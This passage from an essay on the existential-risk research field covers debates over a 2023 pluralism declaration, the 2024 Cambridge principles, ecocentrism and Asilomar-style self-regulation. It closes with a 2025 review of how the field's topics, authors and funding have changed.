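Some readers in the online discussion found the declaration empty. One called its pluralism an "applause light", a phrase that invites approval without committing anyone to much, and asked for a list of neglected approaches worth another look and of others that should stay neglected. Futerman replied that the text had to be vague for people with such different views to sign it, and that he meant it to start a discussion. He then suggested some research of his own liking:

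- giving vulnerability a larger role in accounts of existential risk;
- mapping how one failure leads to another, to find the best places to intervene;
- studying the organisations that create the most risk, and how to reduce their power to do so;
- developing a conservative political philosophy of existential risk from the ideas of Edmund Burke.

The declaration was slightly less empty than the reader claimed, because it named six neglected disciplines: science and technology studies, political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology and sociology. But it did not name any approach that should lose money or staff to make room for them.

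Another commenter thought that calls for diversity were really calls to make effective altruism more left-wing. If differences were always a strength, he argued, the field would need more homophobes, supporters of Donald Trump and people who want China to invade Taiwan. Futerman answered that he did not want racists or homophobes in the community, partly because they would drive others away. He agreed that the line was hard to draw, but did not think this was a reason to give up on pluralism. His answer provides one workable test, excluding people whose conduct keeps others from taking part, but does not settle which lawful but unpopular opinions the field should seek out. The list of disciplines also gives the commenter some support, since sociologists and anthropologists in American universities are overwhelmingly on the political left.

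The same commenter objected to choosing staff by race, sex or nationality. Futerman said that the signatories were not particularly proposing this, and instead mentioned mentoring, wider advertising of jobs, and fellowships in poorer countries. These would enlarge the pool of applicants without lowering selection standards.

A reader familiar with the Cambridge centre said that some dissenting groups there were much more activist than others, and that outsiders took their views for those of the whole centre, though many of its researchers were indifferent or disagreed. According to the reader, this made it harder for quieter dissenters to get a hearing. Futerman accepted the danger and admitted to being loud himself. He hoped that sharing control of funding would help, but this would work only if quiet people got a share too.

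Futerman also did not fully resolve the tension between respecting experts and including everyone else. The declaration called for more thought about peer review and for respect towards people outside the usual circle of experts. Futerman doubted that anyone could be an expert on an event that had never happened, but thought peer review could still improve the field's methods. Those positions are compatible if reviewers check whether a model of crop failure is sound and a wider group discusses what to do about the result.

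### Principles from Cambridge and an ecological view

In March 2024, 27 researchers and collaborators of the Cambridge centre signed "Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival" (CSER, 2024). Ord, Rees and Tallinn signed, as did Kemp. The historian Matthew Connelly, who then directed the centre and had written a book on the population control movement, was listed first.

The principles' signatories cited that movement as one of their main warnings. They recalled that eminent academics had wrongly predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and that others had warned of human "degeneration". They wrote that the resulting campaigns did tremendous harm to people deemed unfit to make their own decisions about having children. In India, for instance, the government sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many under pressure or by force. The best-known prediction of famine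 was *The Population Bomb* (1968) by Paul and Anne Ehrlich, whom Beard and Torres count among the scientists who prepared the way for the field.

The signatories conceded much of what the critics of emergency powers had argued, that a mistaken alarm can cause a disaster of its own. They also wrote that crises had "already ended their world" for many people, which is close to what Danowski, Viveiros de Castro and Whyte had said. They said scientists should identify and measure threats, but everyone must have a say in the response. Cremer and Kemp had asked for a similar division of roles in 2021.

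The signatories described the fight against present injustice as part of "what makes humanity worth defending". That claim does not follow from the number of future lives alone. But the principles do not mention maxipok, transhumanism or the definition of existential risk, so people could sign without changing their views. The principles also do not set up an assembly or vote to give everyone a say.

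The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's undated statement is narrower and more candid about values. GCRI acknowledges that research in the field, including its own, has often embraced utilitarianism, and that some people have found parts of the field unwelcoming to other views. It presents Andrea Owe's paper "Greening the universe" as an alternative. Owe is an *ecocentrist*, someone whose ultimate aim is for ecosystems to flourish. She argues from three premises:

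1. Places and times matter equally, however distant they are.
2. People should do as much good as possible.
3. The good consists in ecological flourishing.

She concludes that humanity should avoid catastrophe so that it can spread living ecosystems across the cosmos. This answers the complaint that the field values other species only for their usefulness, but it keeps the structure of Bostrom's reasoning and replaces simulated minds with forests. It would not satisfy an ecologist who objects to maximising anything across the universe. GCRI knew of only one earlier study of global catastrophic risk that embraced ecocentrism, which suggests that the field had little moral variety.

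### New books and other approaches

Two free books from the Cambridge centre show how far researchers there have applied these ideas. *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) is an introduction to the field with chapters on injustice and on diversity. Its opening chapter, *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), starts with people who worked against nuclear weapons and environmental breakdown over 75 years, not with transhumanism. According to Beard, the book's contributors include volcanologists, lawyers, engineers and NASA's Planetary Defense Officer. Many chapters began at a conference in 2020, so the 2023 workshop cannot have prompted them.

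The chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) offers an alternative to the worldwide policing in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It examines how scientists regulate one another, rather than treating strict control from above and leaving them alone as the only options. Its main historical case is genetic engineering. In 1974 Paul Berg and other biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, although nobody had yet been harmed, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The next year, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Their recommendations later shaped regulation in the United States and elsewhere.

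Sundaram also criticises Asilomar, where only one bioethicist attended and the organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The biologists may also have wanted to head off stricter outside rules. Self-regulation can prevent careless accidents by people who care about their reputation, but it would not stop the few people in Bostrom's scenario who want to destroy civilisation.

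The second book, *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by Beard and Hobson (2024), places "Democratising Risk" just after the history of the three waves. The editors write that the field arguably still pays too much attention to dangers from technologies its members want to develop, such as AI. Another chapter compares the positions of active volcanoes with those of trade routes and factories, and finds that even a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could do worldwide harm. In 2010, for example, a moderate eruption in Iceland grounded about 100,000 flights. Much of the anthology had appeared elsewhere before 2022, so it is better evidence of what the field now teaches than of a change in its research.

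Researchers have also brought in ideas from other disciplines. Noah Taylor, who signed the 2023 declaration, published *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies* that year. Peace researchers distinguish *negative peace*, the absence of war, from *positive peace*, in which institutions also stop harming people through oppression or poverty. The distinction helps in thinking about permanent tyranny, since a world regime that had crushed all its opponents would have negative peace but not positive peace.

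Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on the history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths" and argues they grew where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and keep people from leaving. As elites took more for themselves, these societies became unequal and fragile, until a drought, invasion or epidemic brought them down. Many ordinary people were better off afterwards. Kemp thinks a collapse today would be far worse, because people depend on worldwide trade and governments have nuclear weapons. He recommends citizens' juries and limits on wealth.

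Bostrom's scheme treats the fall of a civilisation mainly as a danger to its potential, whereas Kemp asks who had benefited from that civilisation. His history is relevant to whether inequality makes collapse more likely, but it offers little evidence about extinction, because none of these collapses came near it. Skeletons from former Roman provinces suggest that people grew taller after the empire fell, but they may have eaten better because fewer people shared the land, not because their rulers had gone.

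### Has practice changed?

The broadest evidence comes from *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's publications. Publications rose from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Before 2010, most dealt with the field's foundations or with governance. Research has since spread across ten clusters, including pandemics, climate change and, from 2015, food security. AI is the largest topic, with climate change close behind.

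Most of this diversification happened before the declarations on pluralism. Jehn and colleagues found that the proportions had stayed fairly similar since the 2010s, though variety had increased somewhat in the last few years. They collected their data in July 2024, less than a year after the 2023 declaration and too soon to measure its effect.

The authors are far less varied than the topics. About 75 per cent are men, judging by first names, and around 60 per cent of publications come from the United States and Britain. The field has no journal that covers its whole range, so Jehn and colleagues recommend starting new conferences and perhaps journals.

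Definitions now vary more. Jehn and colleagues describe existential risk as the risk of extinction or of something judged similarly bad, such as a permanent global collapse, without mentioning technological maturity. Most of the AI papers they reviewed focus on extinction. One paper on climate change applies the term to threats to the survival and basic needs of a person, a community or a country. But researchers in most clusters still cite the founding works, probably for their definitions, and Bostrom's 2002 paper remains among the most prominent. The wider range of definitions makes results harder to compare, since a flood that is existential for a village would not count towards an estimate of human extinction risk.

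Critics and longer-established researchers now write together. The 2025 paper on systemic risk by Arnscheidt and colleagues has 12 authors, including Kemp, Beard and Sandberg. Sundaram and Mani thank staff of the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council for help with their 2025 review of the field, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. Their acknowledgement shows contact with institutions that study more familiar disasters, but not that those institutions have adopted the field's ideas.

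The Oxford institute, which had helped to host the workshop, closed eight months after the declaration. ALLFED, whose researchers produced much of the work on food security, shrank as donors turned to AI. The signatories had asked for more approaches and for wider control over funding. The field's books now contain a greater variety of approaches, but researchers who want to study famine or inequality still have far fewer paid positions to apply for than those who work on AI.
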